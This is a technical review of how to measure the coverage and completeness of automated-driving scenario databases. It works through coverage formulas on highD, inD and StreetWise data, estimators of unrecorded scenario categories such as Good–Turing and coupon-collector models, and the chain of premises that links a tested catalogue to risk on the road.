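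Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, measure how much of the recorded traffic fits a fixed set of patterns. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a data set includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, compare the frequencies in a set of test scenarios with those in the target operational domain.

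| Gap | Question | Published notions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalogue to data | Does the catalogue capture what the recordings contain? | DB completeness; Type II coverage and completeness; the pattern matching of Mühlenstädt and Bause |
| Data to ODD | Do the recordings contain what the ODD allows? | Type I coverage and completeness; coverage in *SCOUT* |
| ODD to target operational domain | Does the ODD include what the vehicle will meet? | The comparison by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, but only where the two domains overlap |

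Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein define binary completeness for a use case with its ODD, so their definition covers the first two rows of the table. Their experiment with recorded traffic covers only the first row. The table omits completeness in the sense of the 2025 review because a scenario can be fully described without being in the right catalogue.

### The coverage formulas

De Gelder and colleagues define one formula for Type I coverage and three for Type II. The Type I formula uses tags, which are labels such as "rain" or "actor at left" that an analyst attaches to scenarios. Let N(i, j) be the number of scenarios in category j that carry tag i, and let n be the number of examples the analyst wants for each pair. With a tags and b categories,

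tag-based coverage = Σ min(n, N(i, j)) / (n · a · b),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The minimum prevents 5,000 cut-ins in sunshine from making up for a lack of cut-ins in rain.

Time-based coverage is the simplest of the Type II measures. If M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at instant t,

time-based coverage = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n · number of instants).

For n = 1, this is the share of instants that belong to at least one scenario. Higher values of n allow for scenarios that run in parallel, such as a car ahead braking while another overtakes.

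Actor-based coverage applies the same idea to road users. Let A be the set of relevant actors, for instance every car that comes within 50 m of the ego vehicle, and B the set of actors that take part in at least one scenario. Then

actor-based coverage = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

In the actor-based formula, an actor counts as covered even if its scenario happened when it was far away. The last formula corrects this by averaging, over all actors, the share of each actor's relevant time that it spends in a scenario. If a car drives within 50 m for eight seconds and takes part in a scenario for two of them, it counts as 1 in the actor-based formula and as 0.25 in the time-based one.

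### A worked example from highD

De Gelder and colleagues tried out the formulas on highD, a set of drone recordings from six locations on German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and assumed it could detect everything within 100 m. This produced 109,986 data sets, each with one ego vehicle. Software then searched them for ten scenario categories, including cut-ins, cut-outs, overtaking and several ways of following another car, and found more than 200,000 scenarios.

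The counts for two of the rarer categories are enough to work through the tag-based formula by hand. In this example, the tags describe what a surrounding vehicle does.

| Tag | Ego vehicle changes lane with a vehicle behind | Ego vehicle merges into an occupied lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping lane | 2,156 | 819 |
| Changing lane left | 32 | 13 |
| Changing lane right | 12 | 15 |

With n = 10, every cell has at least ten scenarios and contributes 10, so the coverage is 60/60, or 100%. With n = 100, the top row contributes 100 twice and the other cells contribute what they have:

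(100 + 100 + 32 + 13 + 12 + 15) / (100 · 3 · 2) = 272/600, or about 45%.

The score fell from 100% to 45% on the same data because the analyst chose a different n. De Gelder and colleagues give no general rule for choosing n and refer to other metrics for that purpose.

The choice of tags and categories matters as much. The full table has 18 tags and ten categories, and at n = 100 its counts give a coverage of about 97%. The bottom left cell still has only 12 scenarios, far short of 100, but it now has less effect on the average because there are 179 other pairs. Leaving out the two rare categories would raise the score to almost exactly 100%. An analyst who reports only the average can therefore improve it by dropping the categories with scarce data, which may be the ones that need more recording.

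The tags in this experiment also describe only the type, position, relative speed and movements of the surrounding vehicles, so the score would be the same if every recording came from a dry afternoon. To measure coverage of an actual ODD, de Gelder and colleagues recommend taking the tags from the ODD description, with the help of ISO 34504, a standard that lists tags for scenarios.

### Covering every second

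The ten categories covered about 75% of the time instants in highD. In the other 25%, either no other vehicle was in view or none was doing anything that matched a category. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would bring the time-based coverage to 100%.

The actor-based results show how much a full score of this kind leaves out. Coverage reached 100% only for vehicles in the ego vehicle's lane and at most 10 m ahead. At 15 m the software missed some vehicles, mostly in traffic jams, where the car in front of the leading car can be that close. Coverage was substantially lower for the neighbouring lanes, because a car there counted only while it was overtaking or being overtaken. No category included a car two lanes away as a main actor. If a car keeps level with the ego vehicle in the next lane and the lane ahead is empty, the new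 category covers that instant but does not describe the only other car in the scene.

Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein ran a similar check for city traffic with inD, a data set of 13,499 trajectories from four intersections. Their base scenarios are elementary relations between the ego vehicle and one other object, such as following it. They used rules to identify 59,253 base scenarios and assigned every second of the recordings to at least one. They conclude that the base scenarios are complete "on the given abstraction level with regard to the inD dataset".

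Each rule must define positively what it detects, so that unknown objects don't fall into a category by default. Dividing road users into "vehicles" and "non-vehicles" would violate this requirement, because anything new, such as an electric scooter, would count as a non-vehicle and the catalogue would appear to cover it. "Ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" is a poor category for the same reason, since it describes only what is absent. The result for inD is therefore stronger evidence than the last 25% in highD.

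The experiment is still limited to the catalogue and the data. Glasmacher and colleagues write that inD is "far away from completeness for a reasonable ODD". They also assumed a system for which only the movements of other road users matter, and left perception out. Under these assumptions, a pedestrian in dark clothing and one in a reflective jacket belong to the same base scenario if they walk the same path. The researchers also tested whether a few parameters are enough to reconstruct the recorded movements, and found small deviations. Whether these deviations are acceptable depends on how a particular vehicle would react to them, so they would need simulations with that vehicle to judge this. The experiment provides evidence for one part of a larger argument, in which they try to refute each claim by testing a counter-hypothesis.

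### How a perfect score can be empty

De Gelder and colleagues give an example in which 100% coverage is worthless. If a catalogue has only two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", every instant of every recording falls into one of them, so time-based coverage is complete. But a developer could write this catalogue without looking at any data, and it would contain no hazard worth testing.

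Real catalogues are less crude, but they show the same effect to some degree. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* measured it by having a neural network sort the highD dataset into different numbers of categories. An analyst would need 3,853 samples with 64 categories, and 35,773 with 253, to be 95% certain of having seen every category, including a hypothetical new one that makes up one scenario in 1,000. The broader categories therefore require about a ninth as many samples, but they also mix scenarios that end differently, such as staying in lane and changing lane. The paper concludes that no reliable metric exists for choosing the right number of categories.

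Errors in detection can raise the score as well. All three Type II formulas depend on software that detects when a scenario is under way, and none accounts for that software's errors. If a faulty detector reported cut-ins in 40% of the uncovered instants in highD, the time-based coverage would rise from 75% to 85%, although the catalogue would be no better and the database would contain thousands of cut-ins that never happened. Software that misses real cut-ins lowers the score of a good catalogue. A developer who cites Type II coverage in a safety case therefore needs to report the detector's error rates next to it.

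A coverage score below 100% can be more useful than a perfect one if its categories are more specific. Mühlenstädt and Bause represented each traffic scene as a graph, in which the nodes are road users and the edges are relations such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction". They defined 18 patterns by hand, including a cut-in and a line of four vehicles at an intersection, and searched for them in 17,000 scenes sampled from Argoverse 2, which was recorded in six American cities, and 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes, and an analyst can look at the scenes containing the other 38% to decide which categories to add.

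### From the data to the ODD

Type II coverage has a denominator that an analyst can count, such as the seconds in a recording. An ODD describes infinitely many situations, so the analyst has to replace it with a finite list before calculating a percentage.

The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues sorts coverage metrics by two requirements that Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed in 2015, namely that the metric should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The metrics that meet both include the percentage of predefined states, regions, tags or scenarios covered. Metrics meant to estimate how much remains unrecorded either have no upper limit or would reach 100% only with infinite data. A developer can cover everything on a predefined list because its items are fixed in advance, so full coverage of the list is no evidence about anything left off it.

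Even within the list, the way of counting matters. One metric in the review divides the ODD into logical scenarios and scores each parameter separately. For the cut-in with four parameters and ten values each, ten tests can include every single value and earn full marks, although there are 10,000 combinations. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulated driving, partly corrects for this. It sorts each scenario into bins along six dimensions, such as the kind of interaction and the level of risk. For each dimension, it calculates

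coverage = (admissible bins that contain at least one scenario) / (all admissible bins),

and it then does the same for selected pairs of dimensions, because failures often result from a combination of context and behaviour. Applied to the cut-in, counting pairs would raise the minimum from ten tests to 100. A failure that requires three particular values at once could still escape all of them.

Another way to test a data set is to compare it with a second one. Mühlenstädt and Bause found that a car leaving the lane ahead at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the Argoverse scenes but only 0.3% of those from CARLA. Vehicles following one another while others overtook appeared together in 15.2% of the Argoverse scenes and 1.8% of the CARLA scenes. Within a pattern, they also marked speed ranges that were reasonably common in Argoverse but had less than 15% of that density in CARLA. A developer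 who tests in CARLA can use these results to add the missing traffic. But the comparison cannot reveal anything missing from both data sets, and the six American cities in Argoverse do not represent every ODD.

Pooling databases has a similar limit. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how SUNRISE connected separate scenario databases through a common interface, so that a user can search them as if they were one. This can increase the coverage of an ODD if one owner has recorded what another lacks, such as snow or trams, but not if they have all recorded only dry motorways.

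There is also a trade-off between Type I and Type II coverage. To describe more of the recorded traffic, the developer adds categories, many of them rare. Each new category then needs examples with every tag, so tag-based coverage tends to fall. De Gelder and colleagues say that high scores on both are difficult to achieve, and perhaps unnecessary, since some pairs of category and tag hardly ever occur, such as a cut-in from a neighbouring lane on a single-lane road. They leave suitable thresholds to future work, and until a threshold is justified, a developer who reports 90% coverage has no basis for saying that it is enough.

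### From the ODD to the target operational domain

The term "target operational domain" comes from ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for describing ODDs. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the standard allows the target domain and the ODD to overlap partly or either one to be broader, and in practice the target domain is often broader. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) treats the target domain as impossible to specify, and therefore as a superset of the ODD.

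If the ODD is broader, the developer has done unnecessary work, such as testing a vehicle in light snow when it will be deployed in a warm city. A narrower ODD is dangerous. The developer may have excluded a condition deliberately, as in the example of the trucks and heavy snow, and can then test whether the vehicle responds safely to it. Or the ODD description may never have mentioned the condition, so the vehicle has no instruction to look for it.

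*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents an operational domain as the combinations of values that a list of attributes can take. It notes that the choice of attributes depends on how much detail the modeller wants. Some standards might include the type of asphalt, for example. Suppose an ODD's list has an attribute for rain but none for substances spilled on the road. The ODD then neither includes nor excludes diesel in a curve, and the analyst has no tag for it. A database can reach 100% tag-based coverage of this ODD even though the vehicle has not been tested on diesel.

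De Gelder and colleagues state that a vehicle must deal safely with the conditions it actually encounters, and leave the measurement of how far the ODD covers them to future research. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues goes part of the way. They sort conditions into joint categories such as "adverse weather, urban road, night", and compare the share π of each category among the test scenarios with its share θ on the road:

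distance = ½ Σ |π − θ|.

The result is 0 if all the shares agree and 1 if the two sets have no category in common. Nobody knows the exact shares on the road, so the method estimates them from limited observations and prior beliefs, and gives a range instead of a single distance.

The published example has five factors with two values each, giving 32 categories, and uses 1,600 synthetic test scenarios. The distance is between 0.001 and 0.005, an almost perfect match. But the counts that represent the road appear to be those of the test scenarios themselves. The distance doubles when the weight of the prior beliefs doubles and would be zero if they had no weight, as expected when a set is compared with itself. The example demonstrates the calculation but provides no evidence about any road. More importantly for completeness, the method considers only conditions that lie in both domains, so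 a vehicle that often drives into conditions outside its ODD could still get a distance of zero.

### Has anyone generated a complete set of scenarios?

If recordings will always leave gaps, a developer might try to generate the missing scenarios. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) examined whether existing methods could do this well enough for ISO 21448 (SOTIF). The standard requires tests to cover the ODD and foreseeable misuse, and to reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, but it provides no metric for either. They collected 892 articles published before 2023 and kept 159 on generating concrete scenarios for testing.

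Each scenario was divided into five levels: the road, its equipment such as signs and markings, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving objects, and the weather. Moving objects were the main focus of methods that draw on recorded data or search for dangerous cases. Temporary changes received the least attention on average.

A level has too many possible elements for a reviewer to confirm that a method covers them all, but a single missing element refutes a claim of completeness. Birkemeyer and colleagues found at least one missing element in every method that addressed all five levels. The automated methods lack, for example, gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a defective bulb in a traffic light. They conclude that no existing automated approach is complete with respect to the real world, although covering a delimited ODD is possible.

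These elements are all ordinary, which makes the result more damaging for the methods. But it does not prove that completeness is unattainable, since a method's developers could add gravel and motorbikes. That would cover the reviewers' examples, but it would not show that the next reviewer will find nothing missing. Experts who write scenarios by hand can include whatever they think of, but Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that this does not scale. They call complete coverage infeasible and suggest aiming for scenarios that represent the real world.

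The more recent work described here does not claim completeness with respect to the real world. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible to list every conceivable driving situation and instead aims for tests that cover all essential scenarios in the original design. That goal concerns the ODD and does not address coverage of the target operational domain.

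Generative AI can produce scenarios that are missing from a database because nobody recorded them. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates such methods with an "ODD Coverage Score". It gives each method a value between 0.10 and 1.00 on six dimensions, such as types of road, complexity of interactions and the presence of vulnerable road users like pedestrians and cyclists, and multiplies the average by 100. A method with full marks on five dimensions and the lowest mark for vulnerable road users would score 85. The score is a reasonable way to compare how versatile the methods are, but it does not measure the share of an ODD, or of a road, that the generated scenarios cover.

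## Estimating what the database has not recorded

The counts in a database offer some evidence of how much its list of categories leaves out, which coverage scores cannot show. If an analyst has sorted 10,000 recorded scenarios and every category has turned up hundreds of times, a common category is unlikely to be missing. If dozens of categories have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. The unseen mass is the total probability of all unrecorded categories, which is also the chance that the next scenario will belong to one of them.

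### The coupon collector model

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, looked for a rule for when a developer can stop collecting data. They start from the coupon collector's problem of how many football stickers a collector must buy, one at a time, to own every player. Each recorded scenario corresponds to a sticker, and each scenario category to a player. The answer depends mostly on the rare players because they take the longest to find.

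Used directly, the model would only give the number of scenarios it takes to find the categories that the analyst already has. Hauer and colleagues therefore add a hypothetical undiscovered category with probability p_new. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the R recorded scenarios into categories and calculate the share of each.
2. Add the hypothetical category with probability p_new, and scale the other shares down so that the total is still 1.
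3. Draw categories at random with these probabilities until each has come up at least once, and note the number of draws.
4. Repeat this many times and find S, the number of draws within which a share τ of the repetitions (say 95%) had found everything.
5. Stop collecting if R is larger than S and no new category has turned up.

Steps 3 and 4 are a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses many random trials instead of a formula. In one example, the database holds 50,000 motorway scenarios in 45 categories. For p_new = 0.0001 and τ = 99%, S is 46,561, so the developer can stop collecting data. For p_new = 0.00001, S is 512,982, and the developer needs about ten times as much data.

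The first result means that if a category with a probability of 0.0001 or more existed, there would be a 99% chance of finding it in the data. Hauer and colleagues interpret it as a 99% probability that no such category remains undiscovered, which is a slightly different claim. To calculate that probability, the developer would also need to estimate, before looking at the data, how likely such categories are to exist.

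### Comparison with the failure-free formula

The formula for failure-free miles also applies here if we replace "fatal failure" with "new category". At 95% confidence, n = (ln 20)/p_new. The table compares n with the values of S that Hauer and colleagues found for four sets of categories.

| p_new | ln 20/p_new | Motorway, 15 categories | Motorway, 45 categories | City, 6 categories | City, 30 categories |
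| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 2,996 | 2,991 | 3,001 | 3,063 | 46,007 |
| 0.0001 | 29,957 | 29,966 | 30,312 | 29,988 | 47,876 |
| 0.00001 | 299,573 | 332,544 | 333,595 | 299,330 | 299,600 |

Most of the simulated values are close to those the formula gives. When every known category is much more common than the hypothetical one, the collector nearly always finds the hypothetical one last, so the waiting time depends on it alone. Hauer and colleagues conclude that the number of known categories does not seem to matter.

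The city with 30 categories is different because 15 of them have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. At p_new = 0.001 the collector spends most of the time waiting for known categories. If k categories share the lowest probability p, about k·e^(−pS) of them are still missing after S draws. This falls to 5% when

S = ln(20k)/p.

For k = 5 and p = 0.0001, S is 46,052. Adding a hypothetical category with the same probability raises k to 6 and S to 47,875. Both values of S are within about 0.1% of the simulated values, so this set probably has five categories at its lowest probability.

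But the analyst already has those five categories. If they only need to know whether the data would have revealed a new category that has a probability of 0.001, about 3,000 scenarios are enough. A second database would need 46,007 scenarios to contain everything again. Using that number as a stopping rule is cautious but somewhat reasonable, since a database with several very rare categories may well lack others.

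The two motorway values in the last row are about 11% higher than the formula gives, although S varied by less than 1% between runs. A p_new of 0.000009 would produce them. Hauer and colleagues do not comment on the difference, though it is in the safe direction.

The paper states that three of the four data sets are invented. Only the data for the city with six categories come from recorded traffic, which other researchers had sorted by hand. The table therefore shows how the calculation behaves but is not evidence of how much data real traffic requires. The invented motorway data also do not fit the model. They contain 15 categories after 1,000 scenarios and 45 after 50,000, and the rarest has a probability of 0.003. A category with that probability has a 95% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 draws, so random sampling would have found nearly all 45 by then.

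*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* used this method to calculate its sample sizes for highD, but reached a different finding about the number of categories. For p_new = 0.001, most of the increase in S came between 64 and 128 categories, where S jumped to 29,986. The two findings are compatible, because S depends on the rarest category and a finer division creates rarer ones. The network learned its categories from 9,841 scenarios, so a category with a single member has a frequency of 1 in 9,841. Since ln 20 × 9,841 is about 29,500, one such category would be enough to explain the jump.

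### The Good–Turing estimate

A simpler method estimates the unseen mass directly from the rarest categories in the data. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces it to the cryptographic work of Good and Turing during the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of categories that occur exactly once among n scenarios, then

estimated unseen mass = f₁/n.

The estimate can be justified by removing one scenario from the database at random. If its category occurs only once, none of the other n − 1 scenarios belongs to it, so the removed scenario would have counted as new. The chance of picking such a scenario is f₁/n. On average, this equals the unseen mass after n − 1 scenarios, meaning the probability that the next scenario belongs to an unrecorded category. Adding one more scenario hardly changes that probability.

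Suppose an analyst has 20,000 scenarios in 60 categories, eight of which occur exactly once. The estimated unseen mass is 8/20,000 = 0.0004, so about one new scenario in 2,500 would belong to a category that the database lacks. The estimate does not depend on how the remaining scenarios are divided among the other 52 categories.

If no category occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, even when the analyst has seen only two categories, 50 times each. This zero should not be taken literally. A safer approach is to fix the catalogue and then sort n fresh scenarios into it. If they all fit, the failure-free formula gives an upper bound on the total probability of everything outside the catalogue. With 30,000 fresh scenarios, the analyst can be 95% confident that this probability is below 0.0001. This result is stronger than the one from the coupon collector model, where p_new is the probability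 of a single missing category, and it needs no simulation.

The Good–Turing estimate can be far off when the unseen mass is small. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), even the best method has a mean squared error of at least 0.25/n for the least favourable distribution. The typical error is the square root of this, 0.5/√n, which for 20,000 scenarios is about 0.0035, nearly nine times the estimate in the example. The error may be smaller for real traffic, but an analyst cannot assume so. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a fixed *relative* accuracy for every distribution. A developer who claims to know a tiny unseen mass to within 10%, for example, must therefore assume something about how the probabilities of rare categories fall off.

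### How many categories are missing?

Biologists use related methods to estimate how many animal species they have not yet found. Celin (2019), in *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, tried three of them on data from StreetWise, the scenario database of the Dutch research organisation TNO. Twenty drivers had driven a fixed 46 km route near Amersfoort, in daylight and dry weather. Celin divided the road around the ego vehicle into 12 cells and defined each category by which cells contained another vehicle. With at most six vehicles, this gives 2,510 possible categories.

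The 23,412 recorded items fell into 616 of these categories, and 163 categories occurred once. The Good–Turing formula gives an unseen mass of 163/23,412, or about 0.7%. Three quarters of the possible categories were missing from the data, but together they made up less than 1% of what a car on that route would meet.

Two of the methods, by Chao and Lee, estimate the total number of categories N from the number observed, F:

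N = (F + f₁·γ²)/(1 − f₁/n).

Here γ measures how unequal the categories' probabilities are. It is their standard deviation divided by their mean. If all categories were equally common, γ would be zero and N would be about 620, so only four would be missing. The two methods estimate γ as 2.70 and 4.86, which gives totals of 1,812 and 4,494. The third method, by Chao and Yang, bases the correction only on categories that occur at most κ times, and gives 1,182. These totals imply that between 14% and 52% of categories have already been found, while the true figure is about 25%. Celin set κ to 150 instead of the usual 10 to bring the third estimate closer to one of the others, and notes that a smaller κ would have lowered that estimate.

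The methods were much more accurate when Celin allowed at most three surrounding vehicles. The data then contained 294 of the 299 possible categories, only five of those 294 appeared just once, and the estimates ranged from 295 to 307. The methods are therefore accurate when almost nothing is missing, which is when a developer needs them least. The "true" totals also count every arrangement that is possible in theory. The data contained only four of the 924 possible arrangements of six vehicles, and some of the other 920 may never occur on a road.

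### Saturation curves

An analyst can also plot these counts as the database grows. With at most three vehicles, the numbers of categories seen once, twice and three times eventually fell towards zero, and the estimates levelled off near the true total. With six vehicles, all three counts were still rising at the end of the data. Celin concluded that the database was far from complete. An analyst could have seen this from the curves without knowing the true total.

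The Good–Toulmin formula turns such counts into a forecast. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of categories seen once, twice and three times, and so on, the expected number of new categories in another t·n scenarios is

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

In the StreetWise data, 163 categories appear once, 77 twice and 43 three times. Recording another 10% (t = 0.1) should add about 16 new categories (16.3 − 0.77 + 0.04). Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, note that the forecast can become unstable once t exceeds 1. An analyst can therefore use the forecast to plan the next few months of recording, but not to predict what a database a thousand times larger would contain.

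They also propose a correction for small samples, in which f₁ can change a great deal by chance. It moves the Good–Turing estimate towards 0.5, and moves it further if categories seen once make up much of the observed probability. With logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)),

logit(corrected estimate) = α/(1 + α) · logit(f₁/n),

where α lies between about 37 and 100 and is lower for less reliable samples. In their worked example, a language model answered the same question 15 times and its answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once. The plain estimate is 3/15 = 0.2, the corrected one 0.204 and the true value 0.21. For the StreetWise data, the correction would raise 0.70% to between 0.73% and 0.79%. An estimate of zero stays at zero, so the correction does not help in the case where the plain formula is most misleading. Vipulanandan and colleagues tested it on artificial distributions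 and texts, and not on traffic.

A developer can learn hardly anything about a category's typical speeds and distances from one or two examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore measures the total probability of all categories seen fewer than τ times, where τ is now a number of examples. The Good–Turing estimate for τ = 3 is (f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃)/n. For StreetWise this is 446/23,412, or 1.9%, nearly three times the unseen mass.

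### Gaps within a category

A database can contain every category and still lack the dangerous examples of one. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, propose a measure for this, which they apply to single activities such as braking. Each braking activity has d parameters, such as the average deceleration. From n recorded activities they estimate the probability density f, which describes how common each combination of values is, by placing a small bell curve of width h on every recorded point and adding the curves up. They call the data complete enough when the expected squared difference between the estimate f̂ and the true density is small. Nobody knows the true density, so they approximate the error from the estimate itself:

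J = (h⁴/4) ∫ (∇²f̂)² dx + μ/(n·hᵈ).

The first term is the error from smoothing, which grows with the width h and the curvature ∇²f̂. The second is the error from having limited data, which shrinks as n grows. The constant μ depends on the bell curve.

One study applied this method to about 2,800 braking activities from 60 hours of driving, using three parameters: average deceleration, loss of speed and final speed. The error follows the curve 0.019·n^(−0.18) if all three parameters depend on one another, and 0.017·n^(−0.26) if the deceleration is independent of the other two. Reaching an error of 0.003 takes about 28,000 activities in the first case, ten times the number recorded, but only 800 in the second. Whether the recorded data are sufficient therefore depends on the assumption about independence.

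Based on experience with this data set, de Gelder and colleagues suggest an error of 0.01 for studying ordinary driving and about 0.001 for analysing edge cases accurately. Extending the first curve to an error of 0.001 gives about 13 million braking activities, which would take about 30 years of continuous driving to record at the rate in their data. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data and is very rough, but it shows how slowly the error falls.

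A low error is also weak evidence about rare events, because small densities add very little to the error once squared. Suppose emergency braking makes up 0.1% of all braking and is spread evenly over a region of volume 1 on the scaled parameters. Leaving it out adds about 0.001² × 1, or one millionth, to the error. The data could then meet the threshold of 0.001 without including a single emergency stop. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may care less about exact frequencies than about which values can occur, and this would require a different measure.

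### When the assumptions fail

All the estimates of unseen categories require independent samples, but neighbouring scenarios on a drive resemble one another. Suppose a database has 1,000 drives of 20 scenarios each, and a car that meets an unusual situation, such as long roadworks, meets it 20 times in a row. No category then occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, although the analyst has only 1,000 independent observations. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when each sample depends strongly on the one before, the estimate can keep a constant bias however long the sequence becomes. Counting drives instead of scenarios partly corrects the problem. The number of categories that appear on only one drive, divided by the number of drives, estimates how many new categories the next drive will bring.

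The frequencies in the data must also match those where the vehicle will drive. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios from the mountains. Suppose a category makes up 1% of mountain scenarios and never occurs elsewhere, and the vehicle will meet a tenth of its scenarios in the mountains. The true probability of the category is then 0.001. An analyst with 30,000 scenarios from flat country would put the limit at 0.0001, ten times too low, and recording more of the same roads would lower it further. Analysts can also alter the frequencies themselves. In the highD study, the researchers balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, which helps to train a neural network but does not match how often each occurs on a motorway. Frequencies can also change over time as traffic changes.

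The estimate also assumes that the analyst fixed the list of categories before counting. An analyst who widens "cut-in" to include an odd scenario records no new category, so the run of fresh scenarios that fit the list continues. The estimate also depends on how finely the categories are divided. Pal and colleagues sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors, first by activity alone and then also by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement. The number of observed states rose from 14 to 78, and the share of the data in states with few examples rose too. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data were in states with fewer than five examples. (They calculated these shares from observed frequencies, so states that nobody had recorded contributed nothing.) At the other extreme, a catalogue with only the categories "motorway" and "non-motorway road" has an unseen mass of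 zero.

Finally, a person or software has to recognise a new category when it appears. Celin's software assigns a vehicle to the closest existing class if none matches exactly. On a road with four lanes, it records a car in the leftmost lane as being in the next lane to the right. The neural network in the highD study assigns every scenario to the nearest of its learned categories, so it cannot flag a scenario that fits none of them. If software detects only one in ten examples of a new category, the analyst needs ten times as many scenarios, or about 30,000 instead of 3,000 for p_new = 0.001. If it detects none, finding no new categories is not evidence that they are rare, however many scenarios are examined. Labelling errors can also raise the estimate. If one label in 1,000 were wrong in the StreetWise data, there would be about 23 wrong labels, and many of them could look like categories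 that occur once.

### Why a small unseen mass may not be small enough

Suppose all these assumptions hold, and 30,000 fresh scenarios have all fitted the catalogue, so that the unseen mass is below 0.0001. Suppose also that the vehicle meets one scenario per mile and that one in 1,000 unseen scenarios kills somebody. The limit on deaths from unseen scenarios is then

0.0001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ per mile,

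or 10 per 100 million miles. This is about nine times the American rate of 1.09 in 2013. To bring the limit down to that rate, the developer would need about 275,000 fresh scenarios without a misfit. That is feasible, but the figure of one death in 1,000 is invented, and the database cannot supply a real one because nobody has recorded the scenarios in question. A developer who makes no assumption about it, and allows for a death in every unseen scenario, needs 275 million scenarios. At one scenario per mile, this is the same 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for test driving.

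### The heavy-tail argument

Collecting more data reduces the unseen mass quickly if there are few rare categories, and very slowly if there are many. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that surprises in traffic form a heavy tail, meaning that each kind is extremely rare but there are so many kinds that together they matter. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two cases in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles.

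| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in 1 billion test miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after fixing those seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

In both cases the developer encounters about 1,000 surprises during the test and fixes them all, but with the heavy tail these fixes hardly improve the vehicle.

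The developer can tell the two cases apart with the Good–Turing method, which counts the surprises that are the only one of their kind. There are almost none in the first case and about 990 out of 1,000 in the second. Dividing 990 by the billion test miles gives an estimate of 0.99 unseen surprises per million miles, which is correct. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the slides, and a developer can check that hypothesis against test records if engineers can agree on when two surprises are of the same kind.

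The example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each fix also dealt with 49 similar kinds that nobody had seen, 1,000 fixes would remove about half the tail and double the distance between surprises. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an abstract of Koopman's position paper, says that generalising from observed data will help, but that vehicles must also be able to detect a surprise and remain safe.

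In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives two reasons to doubt that fixes generalise so well. First, many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A car should treat a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign differently from a road worker holding one, although the person, the pole and the sign are all familiar. Second, retraining may fail to correct even a known problem. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

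Koopman wants developers to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, not every one, and expects this to take at least another decade. Until then, he thinks robotaxis depend on remote human assistants to deal with what the software has not learned. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that a vehicle with such help can already do well on roads where it must often meet situations nobody has recorded. But that rate reflects the whole service, including the remote assistants, and it does not show that the unseen mass of any scenario database is small.

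## The argument from the database to the road

Neither a coverage score nor an estimate of the unseen mass is a statement about risk. To get from a tested catalogue to a claim about the road, a developer needs five premises:

1. The system passes its tests.
2. The tests stand for the whole catalogue.
3. The catalogue is complete for the database.
4. The database represents the ODD.
5. The vehicle stays inside the ODD.

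Therefore, the risk on the road is acceptable.

The conclusion needs all five premises, and doubts about them add up. A developer who is 95% sure of each premise can count on only 75% confidence in all five together. If the developer is 99% sure of four premises but only 70% sure that the database represents the ODD, the figure is 66%, and removing every doubt about the other four would raise it only to 70%.

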